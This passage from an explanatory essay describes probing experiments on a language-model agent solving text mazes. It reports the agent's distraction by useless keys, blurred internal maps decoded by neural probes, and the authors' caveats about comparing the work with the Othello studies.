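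Keys caused more trouble. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it sometimes wandered towards the useless key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games, much as the models in ARC-AGI-3 mistook an unfamiliar game for Tetris. In mazes with two equally short routes, the agent succeeded in 71.4% of attempts when one route contained a useless key and 75.5% when neither did. This is weak evidence that keys did harm, because the share of correct moves was slightly higher with the key.

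To see whether the model had a map of the maze, Arghal and colleagues used probes like those in the Othello studies. Probes that were small neural networks identified what was in a square correctly about 69% to 75% of the time, depending on the size of the maze, while linear probes were right only 20% to 39% of the time. The decoded maps were blurred. In the largest mazes, the neural network probe labelled the true goal square as the goal 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares it labelled as the goal were correct, so it must have marked about a dozen squares in a typical maze. These squares tended to be near the right one.

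The researchers then compared the agent's moves with the decoded maps. More than half of the agent's mistaken moves would have been the best moves if the decoded map had been accurate. They conclude that many of the agent's failures come from a faulty picture of the maze and not from a failure to pursue the goal. If so, the agent's worse performance in large mazes is like the caretaker's mistake about the blocked vent.

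There are reasons to be cautious about this. In an open room, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so some mistakes will fit a wrong map by chance. The match improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but extra positions also make a match easier to get. The successful probe was a neural network, so it is open to the same objection as the first Othello probes.

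The map also became harder to decode once the model had reasoned about its next move, with overall accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. The researchers think the model's activity shifts from the layout of the maze towards choosing a move. That is plausible, and the agent has little need to keep a good map anyway, because the maze is still in the text and the agent can look at it again before every step, as Brooks recommended for his robots.

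A map of the maze, like a record of the Othello board, is not yet a world model. The researchers came closer to finding one when they trained another probe to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the next four moves right about 13% of the time, compared with 0.4% for guessing randomly among four directions. Random guessing is easy to beat in a maze, because a walker often goes straight for several squares. Still, the result suggests that the model's activity contains some information about the route beyond the next step.

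The maze evidence is weaker than the Othello evidence because the researchers have not shown that altering the maze agent's internal map changes its moves. If they moved the goal in that map but left the text unchanged, an agent that uses the map should head for the wrong square.
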